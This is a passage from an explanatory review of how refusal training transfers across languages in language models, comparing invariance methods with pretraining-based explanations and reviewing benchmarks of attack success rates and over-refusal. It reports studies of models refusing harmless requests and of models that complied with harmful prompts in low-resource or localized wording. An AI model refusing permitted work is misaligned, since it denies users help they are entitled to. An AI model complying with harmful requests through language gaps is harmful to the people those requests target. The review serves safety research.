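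Training only on refusals could make a model refuse harmless requests. On XSTest's harmless prompts, over-refusal fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. If the researchers used all 250 prompts, Qwen3 went from 4 refusals to 14. After training, no model refused more than 0.56% of multilingual general-knowledge questions. But XSTest is in English, and general-knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so neither result provides much evidence about Bengali or Nepali prompts that only look harmful.

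The ASRs are also less certain in those languages. GPT-4o graded the answers. It agreed with a second automated judge on 97% of English answers, but on only 67% of Bengali, 66% of Nepali and 65% of Swahili answers. Both judges found that the training improved safety.

### Whether pretraining is responsible

All the evidence on refusal so far comes from released models that had already gone through safety training, and developers often don't publish a full list of the languages used in it. Parallel refusal directions might therefore come from multilingual safety training instead of pretraining. Safety training may have included some of the 14 languages that Wang and colleagues studied.

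Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran a cleaner test on a related behaviour. They used DPO to train models to avoid toxic continuations, with 24,576 pairs of examples, all in English, then tested them in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

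The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in several languages. The English training made these neurons less active, so one change affected many languages. The training also transferred better to languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that the model represents these languages less like English because it saw less of them in pretraining.

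*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found the same link between transfer and sentence matching in some models but not in others. A language's share of the pretraining data predicted transfer better. Both results support a role for pretraining, but they are correlations, and languages with more pretraining text also tend to have better translations and more efficient tokenization. None of these studies varied one language's share of the pretraining data with everything else fixed.

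Refusal may also be a harder case than toxicity. Toxic continuations contain toxic words, which a model can learn to avoid whatever the prompt. To refuse correctly, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words. This could partly explain why refusal training transfers less reliably.

### A shared direction as an invariant feature

A direction that indicated harm equally well in every language would be the kind of feature that IRM is designed to find. The two positions would then be partly compatible, because pretraining would supply the feature and safety training would teach the model to use it.

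Parallel directions alone don't meet IRM's condition that a given feature value must mean the same thing in every language. In the invented example, if half the prompts in each language are harmful, a prompt with a score of 5 has a 12% chance of being harmful in English and an 88% chance in Swahili, so the best classifier differs between the two. A developer could make the scores comparable by subtracting 6 in English and 3 in Swahili, then halving the Swahili result. But finding those numbers requires Swahili examples, so this would be domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

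Translation preserves cues such as alarming topics, so a direction that responds to them may look the same in 14 languages and still fail to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic.

The positions also differ on what safety training has to do. If pretraining supplies one strong signal of harm, pooled or even English-only training should be enough for the model to learn to use it. Any further gains would have to come from better representations of the weaker languages, which methods such as MLC and LASA are designed to produce. If instead several signals fit the English data equally well, IRM's supporters would expect comparing languages to help the model learn the right one.

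## Do languages meet the conditions that the theory sets?

IRM can separate signs of harm from misleading cues only if the cues vary across the training languages while the signs of harm overlap. The languages must also be numerous and varied, and the right answer to a request must not depend on its language. How well languages meet these conditions depends partly on how developers build the data.

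### Cues that survive translation

Models do learn misleading cues from refusal training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that recent studies attribute refusals of harmless prompts to superficial features of the wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates such features by deleting the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts, which can leave a phrase such as "write a detailed guide to". In the models' internal representations, the harmless prompts they refused were closer to these remaining phrases than the harmless prompts they answered were.

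IRM cannot discard such a cue if translation copies it unchanged into every training language. The argument below is an inference from the theory, not a published result, and its figures are invented.

In the earlier worked example, the model's reading of the content was wrong 25% of the time in every language. Predictions based on the alarming word were wrong 10% of the time in the first training language and 20% in the second. If the second dataset is instead a translation of the first, the word's error rate is 10% in both. The table shows the loss in an unseen language where that rate is 90%.

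| Data for the second training language | Word wrong in training | Pooled training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 10% and 20% | 0.985 | 0.834 | 0.375 |
| Translation of the first dataset | 10% and 10% | 1.181 | 1.181 | 1.181 |
| Translation, after balancing the word in both languages | 50% and 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With translated data, the rule that fits English best also fits the translation best. It therefore meets IRM's condition, and the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero. All the methods learn this rule, however many translations the developer adds. In the last row, the developer has adjusted the prompts until the word is equally common among harmful and harmless ones. The word then carries no information about whether a prompt is harmful, and pooled training learns the right rule without an invariance penalty.

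Translation does change some cues. English uses "kill" for both people and computer processes, so a language with a separate word for each would weaken the link between the word and harm. Translation errors can also change cues. A translator that reversed the cue at random in one prompt in eight would bring back the 20% error rate. But it would probably distort the content too, and if the content became less reliable in one language, the content-based rule would no longer be invariant.

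The critics have the better case on this condition whenever the training data is a translation. Prompts written separately for each language could give IRM an advantage, but only if their cues happen to vary between languages.

### Overlap between languages

IRM compares languages only at feature values that occur in both. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that linear classification needs this overlap. If the invariant features can take values in a new environment that they never took in training, no method can guarantee good results there. Linear regression does not need the overlap, because a fitted line has a definite slope that extends beyond the data. In classification, many boundaries can separate the same training examples but classify other examples differently. Harmful prompts may still be more common in one language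 than in another, because the condition concerns which values occur, not how often.

Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can beat pooled training only when the environments overlap substantially. As text, languages hardly overlap. A rule that refuses any prompt containing certain English or Thai words could be right in both languages and still give no guidance in Georgian. Any useful overlap has to come from the model's internal representation, which it acquires mainly in pretraining.

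The evidence for overlap is uneven, since refusal directions were roughly parallel in well-resourced languages but not in several low-resource ones. Even where the directions agree, a model must track a prompt's language to reply in it. A flexible classifier could use that information to apply a separate rule to each language, leaving IRM no basis for comparing languages.

This condition favours the view that transfer comes from pretraining. A fine-tuning penalty can bring the representations of the training languages together, but it cannot ensure that those of prompts in an unseen language will fall in the same region.

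### How much a related language adds

IRM needs more training languages than there are dimensions of misleading cues, and that count assumes that each language adds something new. In the earlier example with English and French, the sum of two misleading cues had strength 3 in both languages, so IRM accepted it. A third language halfway between them, with strength 1.5 for each cue, also gives a sum of 3, so adding it would not help IRM reject the misleading rule.

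Arjovsky and colleagues require the environments to be in "linear general position", which means that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. They prove that exact violations of this condition almost never occur. But in practice, if a language is nearly halfway between two others, it would take a great deal of data to distinguish its small difference from sampling error.

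All 12 languages in RefusEU are Indo-European: four Slavic, four Romance, two Germanic and two Baltic. Because they are related, they may act as fewer than 12 distinct environments. But languages with similar grammar can still have different cues, which also depend on what people ask about and how they phrase it.

Kamath and colleagues offer a more hopeful result. Suppose that environments differ in a few adjustable quantities, and that the probabilities of inputs and labels are a very smooth (analytic) function of those quantities. If the inputs and labels are finite in number, almost any two environments are then enough for true IRM to identify every invariant rule. But if the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one quarter of the range may be misleading about the rest. No known smooth function describes how languages such as Polish and Zulu differ, so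 it is hard to rely on the two-environment result.

Variety may not be enough even when IRM identifies all the invariant rules, because IRM must still select among them. Kamath and colleagues describe two signals that are equally reliable when present. The first is missing equally often in every environment. The second is missing less often than the first in the training environments, but more often in some new ones. IRM selects the second because it gives a lower training loss. A sign of harm that a model detects well only in high-resource languages would cause the same mistake.

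### Global and local harms

The theory also assumes that the link between a request and the right answer is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude environments that change the expected answer for given causes, although they allow the amount of noise to differ. Many requests meet this condition. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any language. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) separates such global harms from local harms, which depend on a particular culture or history.

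Law is one source of local differences. A model might reasonably help someone buy cannabis where the sale is legal and decline where it is not. The prompt's language is a poor guide to which law applies, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid or Mexico City.

IRM's main strength can become a weakness when harms are local. Suppose a model should refuse 80% of prompts praising a certain historical figure in the language of a country where that person's followers committed atrocities, but only 10% of such prompts in another language. IRM would discard the name as a spurious feature, although it is a good reason for caution in the first language. Pooled training and group DRO could keep the name as a signal and learn a different rule for it in each language.

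IRM could still work with a more abstract feature, such as "insults an ethnic group", whose link to harm is much the same everywhere. But the model would need to know which words are slurs in the unseen language, which refusal training in other languages cannot teach. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, similarly argue that handling culture-specific harms depends on the breadth of a model's knowledge rather than on transfer between languages.

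### A corpus built from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich built MSafeTemp, a corpus that includes local harms. Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the researchers first had a model remove the few words that made each English prompt harmful and put labelled blanks in their place. The model then translated the remaining template, wrote two paraphrases of it and filled the blanks in the new language. Other models checked the results.

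Each template could be filled with generic harmful terms, harmless terms, or harmful terms specific to the local culture. One English prompt asked for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. The generic German version involved football fans and a referee, while the localized version addressed a far-right movement and targeted naturalized citizens. A small version of Olmo, an open model, refused all five generic versions but complied with the localized one.

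The training collection grew from 2,500 English prompts to about 1.8 million in 44 languages, and the researchers reserved a fifth of these for testing. A separate test set expands 200 prompts from HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark, into 60 languages. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so the over-refusal figures may be too high.

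The table gives results on the HarmBench set. The first three columns of figures are ASRs, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | English originals | Translated templates | Localized versions | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
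| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo appeared perfectly safe in English but was the most vulnerable model after translation, while Llama did worse in English than in any other language. Localized prompts were usually no more effective than translated ones, but they exposed different weaknesses. In a test of two models that kept each prompt's wording fixed and changed only the terms inserted into it, generic and local terms had similar success rates, yet fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term succeeded with both.

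Neuwinger and colleagues then used SFT followed by DPO to train several models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions. These are the HarmBench results, again in percentages, with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after SFT | Over-refusal after DPO | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
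| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

Harmful answers became much rarer in all three models. Apertus also refused fewer harmless prompts than before, but Olmo refused about seven times as many. All three became worse at mathematics.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from this training. On translated prompts, Apertus had an average ASR of 2.3% in those languages after training, against 1.1% in the training languages other than English. The corresponding figures were 3.3% and 2.8% for Olmo, and 2.1% and 2.0% for Llama. The researchers used ordinary pooled training, so a model can resist attacks fairly well in unseen languages without an invariance penalty. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, not with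 models trained only in English, so the results do not show how much the variety of languages contributed.

Zulu and Hausa account for most of the gap in Apertus. Its ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, but it fell to 1% or less in Galician, Catalan and Bosnian, which have close relatives in the training data. Half of the 44 training languages are Slavic, Germanic or Romance. Training on a language did not guarantee protection either, since Olmo's ASR in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

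### What the templates vary

MSafeTemp addresses the problem with translated data by weakening cues in every language rather than making them vary between languages. The same template can appear with harmful and harmless fillings, so its topic and phrasing reveal less about the right answer. This resembles the last row of the invented table, where balancing a cue helps pooled training as much as IRM. The match is only partial, because the checks rejected nearly half of the proposed harmless fillings in the training collection. For SFT, the researchers selected roughly equal numbers of prompts to refuse (about 208,000) and prompts to answer (about 201,000).

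A dataset can repeat the same flaw in dozens of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that, without extra data, almost all the short requests in their training set would have been paired with refusals. A model could have learned to refuse short requests, and comparing languages would probably not have revealed the problem because they all shared the data design that caused it. The researchers fixed this by adding about 25,000 short harmless requests.

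The local terms give each language different cues. For example, a Swiss German term for asylum seekers appears in one language and a Ukrainian slur for Russians in another. IRM needs the same cue to have different strengths across languages, so it has nothing to compare when a term occurs in only one. A model might even learn a new shortcut from the local terms, treating the mention of a local group as a reason in itself to refuse. The training mixture has a category for localized harmful prompts but none for localized harmless ones, and the local blanks in the whole training collection contain only 2,317 distinct terms in about 122,000 uses.

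The corpus also treats the right answer as the same everywhere, because every version has the harm label of its English original. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local term can make a request more serious than its label suggests. So MSafeTemp exposes a model to a wider range of harms, but not to requests that are harmful in one country and acceptable in another.

A researcher could still use it to test IRM. For example, role-play templates could mostly contain harmful requests in Polish and a roughly equal mix of harmful and harmless ones in Thai, while other templates kept the overall share of harmful prompts at half in each language. Role-play would then be a stronger cue for harm in Polish than in Thai, but the language itself would not be a cue.

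### An impossibility theorem from translation

To increase overlap, developers might try to make the internal representations of different languages indistinguishable. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) proves that this can force a translation system to make errors. The proof concerns a system that turns sentences from two source languages into shared features, then translates them into a third language using only those features.

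Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the distributions of correct translations for the two source languages, and let *d* be the total variation distance described earlier. If the two languages' feature distributions are within ε of each other, the error rates satisfy

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ \ge\ d(T_0,T_1)-\varepsilon$$

Suppose a developer trains a system to translate English and Nepali into French, using general texts in English but only sports news in Nepali. If the features have the same distribution for both languages, the French outputs must too, even though the correct outputs are distributed differently. If the distance between the correct output distributions is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 50%, so at least one is 25% or higher. Unlimited data, unlimited computing power or a separate encoder for each language would not lower this bound.

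The bound depends on differences in what the texts are about, not in grammar or vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues show that it falls to zero if all the languages express meanings from the same distribution. Under further assumptions, a system can then learn to translate between two languages without paired texts for them, as long as a chain of other pairs connects them. The bound on its error grows with the length of the chain.

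The same proof works if the output is a decision to refuse or comply. The distance is then the difference between the two languages' shares of prompts that the model should refuse. If that share is 50% in English and 20% in Polish, and the feature distributions match exactly, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. The bound is zero if the shares are equal, as they are in translated data when translation doesn't change the right answers. Translation therefore removes this obstacle, but it creates the earlier one because it also keeps misleading cues the same across languages.

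Local harms still cause a version of the problem when the overall shares of harmful prompts are equal in the two languages. If a prompt and its translation have identical features, a model that uses only those features must give the same answer to both. If the right answers differ for 5% of the pairs, the model's error rates in the two languages add up to at least 5 percentage points.

The theorem is not an argument against IRM, which requires a feature to have the same meaning in every language but not to be equally common. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because the true causes may be more common in some environments than in others. Pooled training and group DRO do not require matching either. The theorem also assumes that the system has no access to the original sentence. A language model usually has this access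 through attention to the words of the prompt, so it can combine a shared representation of harm with information about the language and place.

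## Does training on more languages protect the languages left out?

The invariance view predicts that adding training languages will improve refusal in the languages left out, while the pretraining view predicts little change. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most direct test of this with RefusEU. They started with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed. These models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test prompts, respectively. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with a different set of languages each time.

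### One, six and twelve languages

Each language had 2,889 training examples. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language rather than translating them, using a shared list of crime categories and styles, such as slang or role play. Misleading cues could therefore vary somewhat between languages, though the shared list limits how much.

The table gives the average ASR in the six lower-resource languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

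| Training languages | Training examples | ASR, 8B model | ASR, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% |

The second and third rows test generalization, because neither training set includes the six languages. In the 70B model, adding five high-resource languages to English lowered the ASR in all six omitted languages, from 19.80% to 11.14% in Slovenian but only from 7.50% to 6.71% in Latvian. Training on the omitted languages lowered the ASR much more.

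The order reverses in the 8B model. Adding the five languages lowered the attack success rate in three of the six languages and raised it in the other three, and training on all 12 gave the highest average rate of the three training sets.

Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B model had a lower average ASR across all 12 test languages after English-only training (2.52%) than after training on all 12 (3.52%). On RTP-LX, a separate multilingual test of toxic text, it also did best after English-only training, averaging 0.99% against 2.23%. They nevertheless write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest ASR at both model sizes, and conclude that English alone is not enough. That conclusion does hold for the 70B model, whose ASR was 9.06% after English-only training, about twice the 4.42% of Meta's released version.

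Some of the reversal may be chance. The researchers also trained both models on every language except English, which removes a twelfth of the data and leaves the Polish examples unchanged. Without the English data, the ASR in Polish fell from 5.80% to 2.02% in the 8B model but rose from 0.55% to 8.25% in the 70B model. It is hard to see why English data would raise the Polish ASR in one model and lower it so much in the other. With 1,400 test prompts per language, sampling error on a rate of 5% is only about one percentage point either way, so much of the difference probably comes from training. The paper gives one result per training set and no range over repeated runs.

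### Leaving English out

Training on the other 11 languages lowered the ASR in English from 74.71% to 2.50% in the 8B model and from 81.14% to 2.36% in the 70B model. Adding English to the training data lowered it further, to 1.21% and 0.00%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two training sets differ in size by only 9%. Refusal can therefore carry over almost completely to a language left out of training, at least when that language is English.

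It does not show that 11 languages were necessary. The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Training on French alone used an eleventh of the data and left an ASR of 1.14% in English, which is lower than the figure for all 11 languages together.

### Training on a single language

The table summarizes the single-language runs for the 8B model, which cover every pairing of 12 training languages with 12 test languages. The last column averages over the 11 models trained on a language other than the test language.

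| Language | ASR in this language after training on it | Average ASR in the other 11 after training on it | Average ASR in this language after training on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
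| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

Training on English left an average attack success rate of about 2.7% in the other languages, compared with about 22% for training on Latvian. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian, English examples protected the model better than examples in the language itself.

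Transfer within a pair of languages is also much stronger in one direction than the other. English training left an ASR of 6.16% in Latvian, while Latvian training left 35.00% in English. The model's higher initial ASR in English does not explain this gap, because English training removed 89% of the harmful answers in Latvian and Latvian training removed only 53% of those in English.

The manual audit of RefusEU offers little support for poor Latvian data as the explanation. The auditor judged that the answer the model should avoid was dangerous in 63 of 100 Latvian examples, compared with 93 of 100 English ones. But the count was also 63 for French, the second-best training language, and 96 for Polish.

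### Why transfer might be lopsided

Domain generalization theories treat environments as interchangeable. Swapping the labels "English" and "Latvian" does not change the formulas for IRM, V-REx or group DRO. The cosine similarity of two refusal directions is also symmetric, so it cannot by itself explain why transfer works better one way than the other.

Latvian training protected English worst of all, which contradicts the idea of a shared harm score with a threshold. Under that idea, training on the language with the weaker signal should protect English well. In the earlier invented example, a model that learned to refuse in Swahili by lowering its threshold to 3 would then refuse almost every harmful English prompt, since these scored 10 on average.

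A calculation by Miao and colleagues suggests a better explanation. They approximate how a small training step on one language changes the loss in another. If *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients of the refusal loss in languages A and B, and η is the step size, a step on A changes the loss in B by

$$\Delta R_B\approx-\eta\; g_A\cdot g_B$$

Their version covers only selected parameters. A training step on A lowers the loss in B if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The formula is symmetrical, so a step of the same size on B would lower the loss in A by the same amount.

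The symmetry disappears if training on each language continues until that language's loss has fallen by a given amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two parameters, one shared by all languages and one that affects only Latvian. The English gradient is (1, 0) and the Latvian gradient is (1, 2). Lowering the English loss by 1 requires a step size of 1, which also lowers the Latvian loss by 1. Lowering the Latvian loss by 1 requires a step size of only 0.2, because most of the improvement comes from the Latvian parameter, and the English loss falls by 0.2.

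On this account, Latvian training transfers badly because it mostly changes how the model handles Latvian text. That fits the view that transfer depends on pretraining, since a model pretrained on little Latvian may not connect it well with what it learned in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* also lists uneven pretraining among the main causes of weak safety in such languages. But the RefusEU study did not measure gradients. English may also have had an advantage, because removing a model's refusals need not undo everything its original safety training taught it, and much of that training was probably in English.

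The asymmetry could be a problem for group DRO, which gives more weight to languages with higher loss. If Latvian had the highest loss, the method would shift weight from English to Latvian, even though English examples protected Latvian better than Latvian examples did and helped the other languages far more. Weighting languages by how much they help the others might work better than weighting them by loss.

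### Related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. The attack success rate was 1.93% in Portuguese after training on Spanish, and 2.07% in Spanish after training on Portuguese. But in Italian it was 13.36% after training on French, a related language, and only 2.86% after training on English.

Training on a related language gave only a small advantage on average across the grid. Models trained on a Slavic language had an average ASR of 8.0% in the other Slavic languages and 7.5% in the Romance ones. Those trained on a Romance language averaged 6.6% in the other Romance languages and 8.9% in the Slavic ones. Across both families, ASR was about one percentage point lower in related languages, a much smaller difference than the choice of training language made.

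A small effect of relatedness is compatible with every position. Related languages may share cues, as the invariance view suggests, or the model may represent them similarly because they share words and spelling. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need related languages with very different amounts of pretraining text.

### What else changed with the languages

Training on more languages also meant training on more examples. Each language added 2,889 examples, and every run went through its data three times, so training on all 12 languages involved 12 times as many examples as English-only training. The gain in the 70B model might come from the variety of languages, the extra data or the longer training. A fairer test would keep the total at 2,889 examples, whether they came from one, six or 12 languages. However, the 70B model's ASR in English fell to 0.05%, so it did not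 simply learn too little from the English examples.

After English-only training, the 8B model also often stopped answering in the language of the prompt. In the six lower-resource languages, the share of answers in the prompt's language fell from about 84% to about half, and in Slovak it was only 23%. A refusal in English would still count as safe, which may be why English-only training appears to work better in the 8B model than in the large one, which nearly always kept to the language of the prompt.

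The single-language runs suggest that switching languages affects ASR. After training on French, German or English, the 8B model answered Slovak prompts in Slovak less than a quarter of the time, and its ASR in Slovak was below 5%. After training on Italian or Portuguese, it answered in Slovak more than 70% of the time, and its ASR was about 24%. The model trained on Lithuanian was an exception, as it rarely answered in Slovak but still had an ASR of 12.32%. The paper reports the two rates separately, so we can't tell whether the answers in other languages were the refusals.

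Multilingual training, like English-only training, can cause a model to switch languages. After training on all 12 languages, the 8B model answered French prompts in French only 22% of the time, down from 98%, even though the preferred answers to those prompts were in French.

The most serious problem is that every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, so a low attack success rate in an unseen language may mean only that the model refuses everything. More training data of this kind is unlikely to help. *Refuse without Refusal* trained models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models trained on refusal statements rejected more harmless requests than models trained only on explanations of why a request was unsafe.

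The RefusEU study did not test harmless prompts that look harmful. Its closest check was a set of 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, which a judge model scored from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average score for doing the task correctly fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after training on all 12 languages. Its low attack success rate is less impressive given that it was nearly useless in these languages after training. The 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training and to 3.31 after training on all 12. However, several of the reported correctness scores exactly match the fluency scores, so the table may contain copying errors.

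Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, to test a public 8B model trained on RefusEU. Of those nine, only Italian is in RefusEU. The model's attack success rate was 0.0% in the low-resource group (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 0.1% in the group of Arabic, Korean and Thai. Either refusal transferred remarkably well to languages outside RefusEU, or the model refuses nearly everything. The study doesn't report an over-refusal rate for this model, which would show which explanation is right.

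### Other languages left out of training

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that English-only training against toxic text also carried over to other languages, but all 17 languages they tested had high or medium resources, because the tool that scored toxicity supported no others. The RefusEU results extend this finding a little, since English-only refusal training lowered the 8B model's average on RTP-LX from 15.69% to 0.42% in the six lower-resource languages, which include Latvian and Lithuanian.

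Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, tested refusal in languages less like English. They took 802 harmful English prompts with safe refusals, translated them into several languages and trained only the parts of the model most involved in refusing in English, less than 0.6% of its parameters. They then left out one language at a time. These are the ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language left out | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
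|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 12.69% | 3.09% | 19.36% | 7.62% |
| Afrikaans | 19.42% | 2.12% | 27.30% | 4.13% |
| Korean | 30.47% | 4.23% | 30.38% | 7.62% |
| Nepali | 26.73% | 6.54% | 55.87% | 13.96% |
| Bengali | 65.71% | 12.80% | 72.88% | 15.23% |

The ASR fell by more than half in every case. (Another table in the paper swaps the starting figures for Korean and Bengali between the two test sets, but they are high either way.) Even so, a language's ASR was higher when it was left out of training than when it was included. With Bengali in the training data, its ASR was 0.57% on AdvBench-x and 6.03% on MultiJail, far below the figures in the table. The difference was smaller for Korean, which had rates of 0.39% and 4.12% when it was included.

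English-only training gave inconsistent results. It cut the average ASR on AdvBench-x from 30.22% to 7.22% in Llama but raised it from 7.77% to 42.88% in Google's Gemma 2. Miao and colleagues later trained the same Gemma model on English data alone and reported a fall from 3.80% to 1.16%. The two teams trained different parts of the network, so whether English refusals transfer may depend as much on how developers train the model as on which languages they use.

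In the later study, Gemma's average ASR on MultiJail was 3.87% after English-only training. The average was the same for languages left out one at a time while Gemma trained on all the others. The two averages cover different languages, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little evidence that training on translated data in other languages made much difference to the one left out.

Swahili is a useful further test for *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), whose ten training languages do not include it.

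### How many languages are enough

*CultureGuard* (2025) varied the number of training languages more finely. It trained a guard model (a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) on two to 12 languages and tested it on 20. Performance rose markedly between two and four languages, then levelled off. The researchers chose nine, and found that the classifier did about as well in unseen languages as in those it had trained on.

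This is better evidence than RefusEU provides that a model can tell harmful content from safe content, because a guard model that labels everything unsafe would score badly. But recognizing harm isn't enough for refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still comply.

The early levelling off supports a modest version of the invariance view's prediction. Two languages may share a misleading cue that is absent from a third and fourth, after which adding more languages helps little. The levelling off is equally compatible with the pretraining view, if a few languages are enough for the classifier to learn that its task does not depend on English. Neither explanation requires an invariance penalty.

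Training on more languages does not always make a model safer. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a safe model on a new or invented language can weaken its refusals even if all the new data is harmless. Adding a language without including refusals in its training data may therefore be worse than leaving the language out.

### Recognizing harm or refusing more

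Researchers need both harmful and harmless prompts in the unseen languages to tell whether refusal has transferred or the model just refuses more. Few benchmarks provide both. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, which has 8,400 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in seven languages. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that none of the seven is a low-resource language.

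The best available figures come from MSafeTemp's matched harmful and harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues also used training data very different from RefusEU. Of the 58,272 preference pairs they collected for DPO with their Apertus model, 53,184 had harmless prompts, for which the preferred answer was helpful.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B in six of the 16 languages that their training left out. The last two columns estimate how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts, using the earlier picture of two bell curves and a threshold. The estimate is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

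$$z(1-\text{ASR})-z(\text{over-refusal rate})$$

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but not the distance. The calculation treats every harmless answer as a refusal, which is only roughly true.

| Language left out | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Separation before | Separation after |
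|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 12.3% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Galician | 14.0% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Bosnian | 20.1% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Icelandic | 11.9% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Basque | 29.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Nepali | 30.9% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The ASR fell to a similar level in all six languages, but for different reasons. In Catalan, Galician and Bosnian, which have very close relatives in the training data, the model became much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Nepali, that ability barely changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from the model refusing more readily. The same problem was more pronounced in Irish, another language left out, where ASR fell from 4.6% to 0.6% while over-refusal rose from zero to 14.8%.

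These estimates are rough because a rate of 0.5% is based on very few refusals, and native speakers disputed many of the labels that marked prompts as harmless. Still, a developer who looked only at the ASR would conclude that Nepali and Catalan had benefited equally.

English tests of over-refusal are a poor substitute for multilingual ones. After the same training, Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench, which consists of English prompts that look harmful, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while its average on the matched multilingual prompts barely changed. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts actually harmful, which accounts for part of the difference.

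Graders can also miss refusals outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative, without stating that the model would not help. The judge model usually missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer. One of the models tested was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English and often refused harmless questions. A judge that misses indirect refusals would underestimate this over-refusal, and might make a model look better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Farsi than it is.

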